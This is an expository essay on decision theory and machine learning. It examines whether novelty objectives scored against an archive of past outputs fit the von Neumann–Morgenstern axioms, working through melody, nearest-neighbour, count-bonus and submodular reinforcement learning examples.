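# Whether archive-relative novelty objectives satisfy coherence theorems

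## Preferences, lotteries and the arguments for expected utility

Some AI systems earn reward for producing things unlike what they have already produced. A scoring rule compares each new output with an archive of past outputs. Such an objective is called archive-relative. An output that scores well the first time scores worse the second time, because by then the archive contains it. Expected utility theory is the standard account of consistent choice in decision theory. On that account, a consistent agent behaves as if it attached a fixed number to every possible result and chose the action with the highest average. It is not obvious whether an agent with an archive-relative objective fits this account.

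Suppose a program composes one melody a day and knows only two, A and B. Composing A for the first time earns 3 points, composing B for the first time earns 2, and a repeat earns nothing. On Monday the program prefers A to B. Having composed A, it prefers B to A on Tuesday. This seems inconsistent, because neither melody has changed. But the program could also be consistent, because on both days it seems to prefer a melody it has not composed before. Deciding between these readings requires an exact definition of a preference and of the things that preferences rank.

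### Outcomes, lotteries and trajectories

An outcome is whatever a preference ranks, described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines outcomes as "objects of non-instrumental preferences", meaning things that matter to the agent for their own sake. In its example, a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella can end up dry with nothing to carry, dry with an umbrella to carry, or wet.

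A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 60% chance of getting wet and a 40% chance of staying dry with free hands. An outcome that has probability 1 also counts as a lottery.

A preference relation compares lotteries two at a time. L ≽ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M. If L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written L ~ M. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many economists treat a preference as a disposition to choose, while most philosophers treat it as a judgment that explains the choice.

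A trajectory, also called a history, is the sequence of observations and actions from start to end. "A on Monday, B on Tuesday" is a short one. But the mathematician Lionel Levine, in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), includes the environment's hidden states in the trajectory and uses "history" for what the agent has seen and done so far.

### The four axioms and the theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences over lotteries, now known as the VNM axioms. For any lotteries L, M and N, they are:

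- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. An agent offered a holiday in Amsterdam or in Bangkok prefers one of them or is indifferent, and cannot find them incomparable.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. An agent that likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
- Independence: for any probability p above 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. An agent that prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam still prefers it when a coin toss decides between that holiday and a week at home.
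- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between M and the mixture pL + (1−p)N. A person who crosses a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill accepts a minuscule chance of death for a small gain.

The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a real number to each outcome, such that

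L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)·u(o),

where L(o) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome o, and each sum runs over all outcomes. The function u is a utility function, and each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. Only two things about u are arbitrary, its zero point and its unit: au + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences.

Utilities can be derived from preferences between lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) is the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the agent finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. Starting with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff would give 4 for Bangkok, which is the same position on a different scale.

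The spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose the walker assigns 0 to getting wet, 5 to carrying an umbrella and 10 to staying dry with free hands. With a 60% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the numbers are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. A ranking of outcomes alone therefore does not determine what an agent should do under risk.

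### Doubts about the axioms

Each of the axioms can be disputed. Completeness is hard to accept when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory uses the example of comparing teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. If a preference is merely a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically because the agent must pick something, but if a preference is a judgment, the agent may not have made one. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness, though most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other conditions.

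*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people who supply it must always favour one alternative and may not call two alternatives incomparable. Forcing a perfectly rational person to choose can make them appear to have limited rationality.

The best-known problem for independence is a case that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose the option with the $2,500 prize.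 In each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so independence requires that they not affect which option a person prefers. No assignment of utilities to sums of money makes both of these choices maximize expected utility.

Describing the outcomes differently can remove the violation, which is directly relevant to the melodies. A person who gambles in the first choice and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain $2,400. In the second choice there was no certain $2,400 to turn down. If the person minds that difference, "nothing" and "nothing, after giving up a sure thing" are separate outcomes. The two pairs of gambles then no longer share the structure that independence needs, so the same choices no longer violate it.

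### From axioms to money pumps

The VNM result is a representation theorem. It shows that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximizing the expected value of a utility function exactly when they satisfy the VNM axioms. If an agent violates an axiom, its preferences can't be represented this way. The theorem doesn't involve trades or losses, and it doesn't show that violating an axiom is foolish.

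Defenders of the axioms usually argue for that further conclusion with money-pump arguments. A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and so will pay for a series of trades that returns it to the fruit it started with. These arguments need premises about how the agent trades and what it foresees, and a critic can reject those premises while accepting the whole VNM proof.

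Writers on AI safety also use these arguments to support a prediction that advanced AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. Levine makes a cautious version of this prediction. An agent with cyclic preferences ends up poorer than it began, so competition may over time favour agents that an observer can model as maximising something. AI Impacts likewise describes a pressure towards coherence that could be too weak to matter in many cases, and that applies only to entities with preferences their own choices could frustrate.

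### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI often use "coherence theorems" for both representation theorems and money pumps. Levine applies the term to the VNM theorem itself. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' value systems, defines "coherent" preferences as complete and transitive, without mentioning exploitation. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth describes the theorems as implying that a system either maximises some utility function or throws away resources.

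Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to this last usage. He defines a coherence theorem as a result stating that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and he denies that any such result exists. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Domination does not appear in the VNM theorem or in Leonard Savage's similar theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with expected-utility maximisation, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

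Much therefore depends on completeness. Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option breaks indifference, so someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it holds $11. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Such an agent has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

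Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. Holding A, it might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up with something worse than it started with. But its preferences never require it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent refuse anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and knows in advance which trades it will be offered escapes every money pump for completeness without acting against its preferences. He adds that the money pumps the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives for the other axioms in a 2022 book all assume completeness, so those arguments don't apply to agents with gaps.

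Gustafsson's defence relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. The proposed policy openly violates this principle, since the agent has to remember what it turned down. Thornley, who comments under the name EJT, replies that what rationality requires is beside the point when the question is how advanced AI systems will behave. This reply seems fair, although it does not settle how many systems would adopt such a policy.

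The first criticisms in the comments were mostly about wording. The commenter habryka called the title "straightforwardly wrong" because the theorems are real and relevant to coherence. Habryka argued that by the same reasoning one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem sometimes fail. Habryka also found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another commenter, Adele Lopez, preferred a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent following certain principles has a certain property. EJT accepted that the VNM theorem qualifies under that definition. He denies a specific and fairly weak claim, that every agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

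In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, Charlie Steiner and a commenter named Lucius made the more substantial reply that decision theory is about outward behaviour. An agent that follows the protective policy may have gaps in its preferences and a memory, but it behaves like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley answered that coherence arguments, at least, are not only about outward behaviour.

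The reply works only for a single run of trades. Suppose the agent starts with A, swaps it for B, and then refuses A− because it has turned down A. A utility function that fits this run must have u(B) ≥ u(A) > u(A−). Now suppose the same agent starts with B, has never had the chance of A, and swaps B for A−. The policy allows this swap, which requires u(A−) ≥ u(B). No function on A, A− and B satisfies both conditions. A function on whole sequences of trades could fit both runs, because it can assign B one value after A and another at the start. Wentworth found the same pattern in financial markets. As he recounts in *Why Not Subagents?*, a market of utility-maximising traders is not exploitable, but the market itself does not maximise a utility function, because its implied preferences depend on the path it has taken and so are incomplete.

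### What the theorem leaves open

The narrow claim in the title of Thornley's essay holds under his definition, but his critics mostly rejected that definition. Whether or not one accepts it, an agent whose preferences satisfy the VNM axioms has a utility function over outcomes, and the theorem doesn't restrict what the outcomes are. Levine states the theorem for any finite set of outcomes and gives the set of trajectories as an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, the philosopher John Broome makes a related point in defence of transitivity, that if the context of a choice changes how an agent sees an option, the description of the option should include that context.

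The melody program's outcomes can be defined in at least two ways. If the outcomes are single melodies, the program ranks A above B on Monday and B above A on Tuesday. If they are two-day sequences, AB and BA earn 5 points each, AA earns 3 and BB earns 2, and these totals are the same on both days. The theorem applies equally well to either set of outcomes, so choosing between them requires a reason from outside it. Describing outcomes in more detail also has a drawback, because with enough detail almost any behaviour can count as maximising something.

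## How novelty scores are computed from an archive

The melody program uses the simplest scoring rule, giving full points for a first performance and none for a repeat. Most real systems also have to score outputs that resemble earlier ones without matching them, so they use distances, counts or a mixture of both. The choice of formula matters for coherence because under some formulas the total score depends only on which outputs the system has made and how often, while under others it also depends on the order in which it made them.

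### One scoring cycle

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, an early archive-relative method, in 2008. It is a variant of an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them and selects which to keep. Selection normally favours the candidates closest to a goal, but novelty search favours those that behave least like their predecessors. Lehman and Stanley (2011) report in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that novelty search solved a maze with misleading dead ends in 39 of 40 attempts, while selection for closeness to the exit solved it in three of 40.

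If each candidate is a controller for a robot in a maze, one cycle runs as follows:

1. The algorithm slightly alters an existing controller and runs the new one in the maze.
2. It describes the result with a few numbers, such as the coordinates of the robot's final position.
3. It measures the distance from this point to the points in the archive, and usually to those of the current population as well.
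4. It gives the controller a score, which is high if the nearest points are far away.
5. It adds some of the new points to the archive.

The description determines what counts as a repeat. Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out in *Abandoning Objectives* that many different candidates can produce the same behaviour. Two controllers with nothing in common count as the same if both leave the robot stuck in the same corner.

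A poor description can make the score useless. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested a method called NovelD on tasks from a dungeon game. NovelD rewards an agent only for observations it has not yet met in the current episode (one run from start to finish). The observations included a time-step counter, so every one was different, and NovelD failed completely. When it counted only the agent's position, it solved a task with several rooms but failed another called Freeze. When it counted the game's text messages instead, it solved Freeze but failed the task with several rooms.

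Systems also differ in what they add to the archive. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, compare adding the most novel candidates with adding random ones. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) adds any candidate that scores above a threshold. In Doncieux and colleagues' version, parents compete with their offspring for a place in the next generation, and the algorithm recomputes all their scores each time, so a controller can lose its place even though its behaviour has not changed.

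For this reason, Lehman and Stanley deny that novelty is an objective in their field's usual sense. Such an objective describes a region of the search space that evolution should reach, whereas novelty is relative to earlier behaviours and "constantly changing". This sense is narrower than decision theory requires. A rule that ranks whole trajectories could still be fixed even if it favours no particular region.

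### Distances, counts and ellipses

The novelty search score of an output x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x and the designer chooses k. Suppose the archive holds the numbers 0, 1 and 5, and k is 2. The output 2 lies at distances 2, 1 and 3 from them, so it scores (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. If the system adds it to the archive and produces 2 again, the nearest distances are 0 and 1, and the repeat scores 0.5. An exact repeat is therefore not always worthless. It always scores 0 when k is 1, because its nearest neighbour is then its own earlier copy. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), a study of evolutionary search guided by language models, uses this nearest-neighbour distance to measure how much each candidate differs from all earlier ones.

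Other formulas come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the agent's position in a maze. A count bonus for reaching state s is

β / √N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits so far, including the current one, and β sets the weight of the bonus. With β = 1, successive visits to the same state earn 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.5. A first-visit bonus is harsher, with 1 for the first visit and 0 for every later one. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give both formulas and trace the square-root version to a 2008 paper by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman.

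Counts do not work when the agent never meets exactly the same state twice. Henaff and colleagues therefore developed an elliptical bonus, under the name E3B. A neural network turns each state into a vector of features φ, and the bonus is

b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ, with C = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant that makes C invertible. The bonus is large when φ points in a direction that few earlier vectors share. For example, if λ = 1 and the only earlier vector is (1, 0), C is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The bonus is then 1/2 for another (1, 0), 0.82 for (0.6, 0.8), and 1 for (0, 1). If every state has its own axis, the bonus is 1/(N + λ), where N is the number of earlier visits to that state. The elliptical bonus therefore extends a visit count to near-repeats. It also shows that an archive need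 not be a list of outputs, since the formula uses the earlier states only through C.

These formulas are still in use. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies the elliptical bonus to a language model's answers, with feature vectors taken from the model's internal activations. *Count Counts* (2025) adds a count-based bonus when training language models to reason, and scales it down so that it does not outweigh the reward for the final outcome. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 objectives that work without any external task, several of which use nearest-neighbour distances. One of the most successful was Never Give Up, a 2020 method that multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. In a game about gathering and crafting, an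 agent that had first explored this way scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch.

### Whose objective it is

The VNM axioms concern the preferences of the agent that makes the choices, and in a system with an archive it is not always clear which agent that is.

The simplest case is an agent that can observe its archive and choose accordingly. The melody program is one example, because it has access to the melodies it has already composed. Creus Castanyer and colleagues built agents of this kind by adding the visit counts, or the matrix C, to the agents' input. Such an agent can predict that a state it has visited before will earn little reward.

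More often, designers use novelty scores to train a policy that has no access to the archive. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, and training makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that the training software always has the counts, because it needs them to calculate the bonus, but standard methods don't show them to the agent. The policy therefore gets a smaller reward than before for the same action in what looks like the same situation.

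In the experiments in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026), the network that calculates the bonus is separate from the policy's memory and affects the policy only through the reward. One task required the agent to find an invisible path and remember it. With a small penalty for each step off the path, none of the six network designs ever succeeded without a bonus, while the best two succeeded 55% and 58% of the time with the E3B bonus. Without the penalty, adding the bonus reduced the success rate of a policy with no memory from 6% to almost zero. The same scores can therefore produce quite different behaviour, depending on what the policy can remember.

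Tuyls and colleagues trained a language model by having it write a group of answers to each question, with each answer written without seeing the others. An answer's bonus depends on how much it differs from the rest of its group, so the archive is just that group, and earlier groups don't enter the formula. The trained model produced more varied attempts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it needed 80 attempts per problem to match what a model with standard training achieved in 256. But it would be odd to say that the model prefers answers absent from an archive, since it has never had access to one.

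An evolutionary loop is different again, because the individuals it scores don't make choices. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a system that recommends, for example, which company a buyer should acquire. Each recommendation pairs a company from a fixed list with a written reason for choosing it. A statistical rule first picks a company by adding its estimated quality to a novelty bonus, which is its distance from the most similar company already in the archive. A language model then writes the reason, with three randomly chosen archive entries as examples.

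The system next converts the recommendation into a vector and finds its three nearest neighbours in the archive. A second language model judges whether the recommendation is novel compared with those three. If so, the system adds it to the archive. If not, the judge compares it with its nearest neighbour without knowing which of the two is new, and only the one it picks stays in the archive. Each run repeats this 1,000 times, starting with ten entries in the archive.

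If anything in this system has a preference for novelty, it is the loop as a whole. No individual recommendation has one, just as no individual controller in a maze does. The model that writes the reasons doesn't learn from the novelty verdicts, although its instructions allow it to propose an angle that the three examples miss. The selection rule updates its estimates only from quality scores.

Other recent systems use novelty at different points in the loop:

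- *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) keeps an archive of AI agents and chooses which of them will produce offspring by combining performance with distance to the nearest neighbours.
- *Hyperagents* (2026) also selects parents from an archive, with a novelty bonus that shrinks as an agent produces more working children. An agent can lose this bonus without any similar agent entering the archive.
- *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compares each new program with existing ones and, if the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, asks a language model whether the difference is meaningful.

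### When the order changes the total

Suppose that an archive contains only the number 0, the score is the distance to the nearest archived number, and every output enters the archive. A system is going to produce 1, 2 and 4. The archive will contain 0, 1, 2 and 4 at the end, whatever the order, but the total score varies:

| Order | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 1 + 3 + 1 | 5 |
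| 2, 1, 4 | 2 + 1 + 2 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 2 + 2 + 1 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 4 + 1 + 1 | 6 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7 |

Starting with 4 scores the full distance from 0, and the system can still score afterwards by filling the gap. Working up in small steps scores less because each output is close to the one before. A system that maximises its total would therefore make the most extreme output first. It ranks 4, 2, 1 above 1, 2, 4 although both produce the same collection, so its preferences cannot depend only on the final collection.

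Count bonuses, by contrast, give the same total whatever order the outputs come in. With β = 1, the sequence A, A, B earns 1 + 0.71 + 1, and A, B, A earns 1 + 1 + 0.71. An output that the system makes n times always contributes β(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n), wherever it appears in the sequence. The first-visit bonus adds up to the number of different outputs, so its total doesn't depend on order either.

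There is a general reason for this. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each possible archive, and let A + x be the archive A with the output x added. Suppose that each score is the resulting gain in f:

score of x = f(A + x) − f(A).

Call the initial archive A₀ and the archive after the t-th output Aₜ. The total after T outputs is

[f(A₁) − f(A₀)] + [f(A₂) − f(A₁)] + … + [f(A_T) − f(A_{T−1})].

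Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes to f(A_T) − f(A₀). If the final archive records only what the system made and how often, making the same things in a different order gives the same archive and the same total.

The converse also holds. Suppose that, from a given initial archive, every order of the same outputs earns the same total. We can define f(A) as the total for producing A from that starting point. Producing A and then x earns f(A) plus the score of x. This total is f(A + x) by definition, so the score of x is the gain f(A + x) − f(A). The nearest-neighbour totals in the table depend on the order, so nearest-neighbour distance is not the gain of any function of the archive.

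The elliptical bonus also fails this test in general. Take λ = 1 and the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). If (1, 0) comes first, the bonuses are 1 and 1.5, a total of 2.5. If (1, 1) comes first, they are 2 and 0.67, a total of 2.67. Replacing each bonus b with log(1 + b) removes the difference, because log(1 + b) equals the increase in log det C. The total is then log 5 in either order.

The proof also assumes that every output enters the archive and stays there. Removing old entries or setting an entry threshold violates this assumption. Suppose the archive holds 0 and admits only outputs whose nearest neighbour is more than 1.5 away. If the system then makes 2 and 3, only the one it makes first enters. The comparisons in QD-Rec can have a similar effect, because the losing recommendation leaves the archive or never enters it.

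### Discounting

Most reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards. They multiply the reward at each successive step by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. This makes the order matter again even when each score is a gain. The two melodies earn 3 and 2 points in either order, for a total of 5. With γ = 0.9, composing A first earns 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, while composing B first earns 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. In general, the discounted total is

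γ^(T−1) f(A_T) − f(A₀) + (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(t−1) f(Aₜ), summed over t = 1 to T − 1.

The last term contains the intermediate archives, which no longer cancel. An agent does better if it reaches valuable archives early, so it makes its most novel outputs first. This effect disappears when γ = 1.

A novelty score of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would restore the cancellation, where s and s′ are the states before and after a step and Φ is any function of the state. As Malegaonkar and colleagues explain, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding a bonus to a reward preserves optimal behaviour exactly when the bonus has this form. Neither E3B nor NovelD has this form, so both may change which policy is best.

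With archives in place of states, the same formula is γf(A + x) − f(A). Its discounted sum telescopes to γ^T f(A_T) − f(A₀), so the two melodies earn 4.05 in either order. For a fixed number of outputs, the way the designer writes the score therefore determines whether the discounted total depends on their order.

### Submodular reinforcement learning

Novelty scores usually shrink as the archive grows. When the scores are gains, this property has a precise definition. A function F on sets is submodular if, for any set A contained in a larger set B and any element v outside B,

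F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

Adding v to the smaller set helps at least as much as adding it to the larger one. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study agents whose reward for a whole trajectory is a function F with this property. In one example, a drone surveys gorilla nests, and a location is worth less if the drone has already covered the area around it. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of F over its trajectories. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a state's reward does not depend on earlier visits, is the special case in which the gains never shrink.

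Prajapat and colleagues handle repeated visits by labeling each state with the time the agent reaches it, so visiting the same state at two different times adds two elements to the set. Count bonuses and first-visit bonuses fit this framework because they use the labels only to count visits, but F may also depend on the times themselves.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the example of drones that monitor traffic. A road loses its value when a drone observes it and gradually regains that value as the information becomes outdated. The gains still telescope, but visiting the same roads in a different order produces a different set of timed visits, so the total may differ.

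*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also uses telescoping, dividing a team's reward at one moment into the gains from adding its members one at a time. The order changes each member's share but not the total. If two drones see the same object, all the credit for it goes to whichever one the calculation adds first. The gain for one output likewise depends on which outputs were added before it, so it is a poor measure of that output's value on its own.

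This theory does not cover nearest-neighbour distance, because its scores are not the gains of any function F, even though they never rise as the archive grows. Zolfimoselo and colleagues mention extensions to objectives that depend on the order of selection, but these assume that removing an element from a permitted selection leaves another permitted selection. Paths do not meet this assumption, because an agent cannot skip a place it has to pass through.

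Prajapat and colleagues also proved that maximising a submodular reward is hard even to approximate. Let OPT be the highest achievable return. For any ε > 0, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem can guarantee a return of at least

OPT / (log OPT)^(1−ε)

on every problem, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. No fixed fraction of the optimum, such as a half or a hundredth, can be guaranteed either. This holds even if the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

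The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding a walk of limited length that maximises a submodular function of the places it visits. Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025), in *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, derive the result from another hard problem, finding a network's minimum-weight tree that includes at least one point from each of several groups.

Much of the difficulty comes from the agent having to travel between elements. If an agent can freely choose a fixed number of elements and F never decreases as the set grows, always taking the element with the largest gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum. Zolfimoselo and colleagues cite this standard result. The assumption of free choice roughly holds for a program that can compose any melody at any time, but not for a robot that must cross one room to reach another.

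The hardness result concerns the worst case, and better guarantees are possible when the gains do not shrink too far. The curvature c measures the largest proportion of its initial value that any element can lose. It is 0 when gains never shrink and 1 when an element can lose all its value. Prajapat and colleagues developed an algorithm that credits actions with the gains that follow them, and existing methods of this type can guarantee a fraction 1 − c of the optimum. With a count bonus over 100 steps, the hundredth visit to a state earns a tenth of what the first did, so the curvature is 0.9 and the guarantee is a tenth of the optimum. With a first-visit bonus, the curvature is 1 and the guaranteed fraction is zero. The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes a related method that also covers rewards whose gains grow, or grow in some places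 and shrink in others.

Zolfimoselo and colleagues improve on this for cases in which old visits gradually stop mattering. Their measure c_m is the largest proportion by which visits more than m steps ago can reduce a current gain. Policies that use only the last m + 1 states can then achieve at least (1 − c_m)/(2 − c_m) of the optimum, apart from estimation error, even for a team. In the traffic example, c_m is e^(−r(m+1)), where r is the rate at which a road regains its value. With r = 0.5 and m = 3, c_m is about 0.14 and the guaranteed fraction is 46%. If roads never regain their value, as with a first-visit bonus and a permanent archive, c_m is 1 for every memory shorter than the whole episode, so the guaranteed fraction is zero.

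## Whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold

The melody program gets 3 points for a first A and 2 for a first B. Whether its preferences satisfy the VNM axioms or fall outside the theorem depends on whether the outcomes are single melodies or whole sequences of melodies.

### Single outputs as outcomes

If the outcomes are single melodies, the program prefers A to B while its archive is empty, and B to A once the archive contains A. This reversal does not violate the axioms, because the two preferences belong to different relations, one for each archive. No single preference relation can contain both A ≻ B and B ≻ A, since A ≻ B means, by definition, that B ≽ A is false.

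Each preference relation satisfies all four axioms on its own. With an empty archive, the program acts as if u(A) = 3 and u(B) = 2, so it would give up a guaranteed B for a lottery between A and silence if the chance of A were above 2/3. With A in the archive, it acts as if u(A) = 0 and u(B) = 2, so it would refuse every such lottery.

The VNM theorem assumes a single preference relation over lotteries. No single relation covers both days here, so the theorem does not apply. A failed premise is a much weaker finding than a contradiction. To prove a contradiction, a critic would have to show that a single relation violates an axiom, which requires the extra assumption that the ranking of melodies does not depend on what the program has already composed. None of the four axioms contains this assumption, and ordinary preferences violate it, as when someone wants soup before dinner but no more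 after eating it.

Economists have a standard way to connect the separate relations. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) studies decision makers whose tastes depend on their past. He starts from a single "grand preference" over life paths, each of which joins a history to a plan for the future. After history h, plan f is at least as good as plan g exactly when the path (h, f) is at least as good as (h, g). The preferences after each history are thus parts of one larger relation. Without that relation, the separate preferences could be arbitrary and would not determine how a plan after one history compares with the same plan after another.

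### A utility function on trajectories

For an archive-relative objective, the scores themselves supply the larger relation. Let τ be a trajectory with outputs x₁, x₂, …, x_T, let A₀ be the initial archive, and let Aₜ be the archive after the t-th output. If s(x; A) is the score of output x against archive A, define

u(τ) = s(x₁; A₀) + s(x₂; A₁) + … + s(x_T; A_{T−1}).

The objective scores each output against the archive at that moment. The function u stays fixed as the archive changes during the run. Given the initial archive and the rule for updating it, the trajectory determines every later archive and therefore the total score.

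For two days of melodies, u assigns 5 to AB and BA, 3 to AA and 2 to BB. If the program can also stay silent for 0 points, A followed by silence is worth 3 and B followed by silence is worth 2, so A ranks above B on Monday if silence follows. On Tuesday, if Monday's melody was A, B ranks above A because it would bring the total to 5, while another A would leave it at 3. The Monday ranking depends on the plan for Tuesday. AB and BA are equally good, so a program that intends to compose both melodies has no reason to start with A.

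It is also possible to go from utilities to scores. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine when maximising a sum of rewards can express a goal. Given a utility function on histories, they define the reward for a new step t after history h as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history with the new step added. Applied to the function u above, this formula returns the original novelty score. It can require memory of the entire history, and a reward that depends only on the latest step needs a further axiom.

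A score that depends on the order of outputs is compatible with the VNM axioms. Under the nearest-neighbour score, the sequence 4, 2, 1 earned 7 points and 1, 2, 4 earned 4, although both left the same archive. The sequences are different trajectories, each with a fixed utility, and the axioms do not require those utilities to be equal.

### Checking the axioms

Suppose that an agent ranks lotteries over trajectories by the expected value of u, written U(L) = Σ L(τ)·u(τ). If each lottery has finitely many possible trajectories and each trajectory has a finite total, U(L) is always an ordinary real number. The four axioms then follow from facts about real numbers:

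- Completeness: of any two real numbers U(L) and U(M), one is at least as large as the other, so the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if U(L) ≥ U(M) and U(M) ≥ U(N), then U(L) ≥ U(N).
- Independence: the expected utility of pL + (1−p)N is pU(L) + (1−p)U(N). Replacing L with M changes only the first term, so the comparison has the same result as before for any p above 0. For example, AA beats BB by 3 to 2. If a coin toss may replace either of them with AB, the mixtures are worth 4 and 3.5. The gap halves but keeps its direction.
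- Continuity: if U(L) ≥ U(M) ≥ U(N), and U(L) is greater than U(N), the probability p = (U(M) − U(N)) / (U(L) − U(N)) makes the agent indifferent between M and the mixture. With AB, AA and BB, p is (3 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1/3, and a one-third chance of 5 with a two-thirds chance of 2 is indeed worth 3. If all three utilities are equal, any p will do.

This is the easy direction of the VNM theorem, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives machine-checked proofs of the theorem in Lean 4. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note that the theorem covers lotteries over finite trajectories "without any additional assumptions". But they also warn that each trajectory becomes a separate item with its own utility, and that an agent may need to know its whole past to choose well. The check above doesn't depend on u measuring novelty, so any other function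 of trajectories would pass it too, which is why some critics call trajectory utilities empty.

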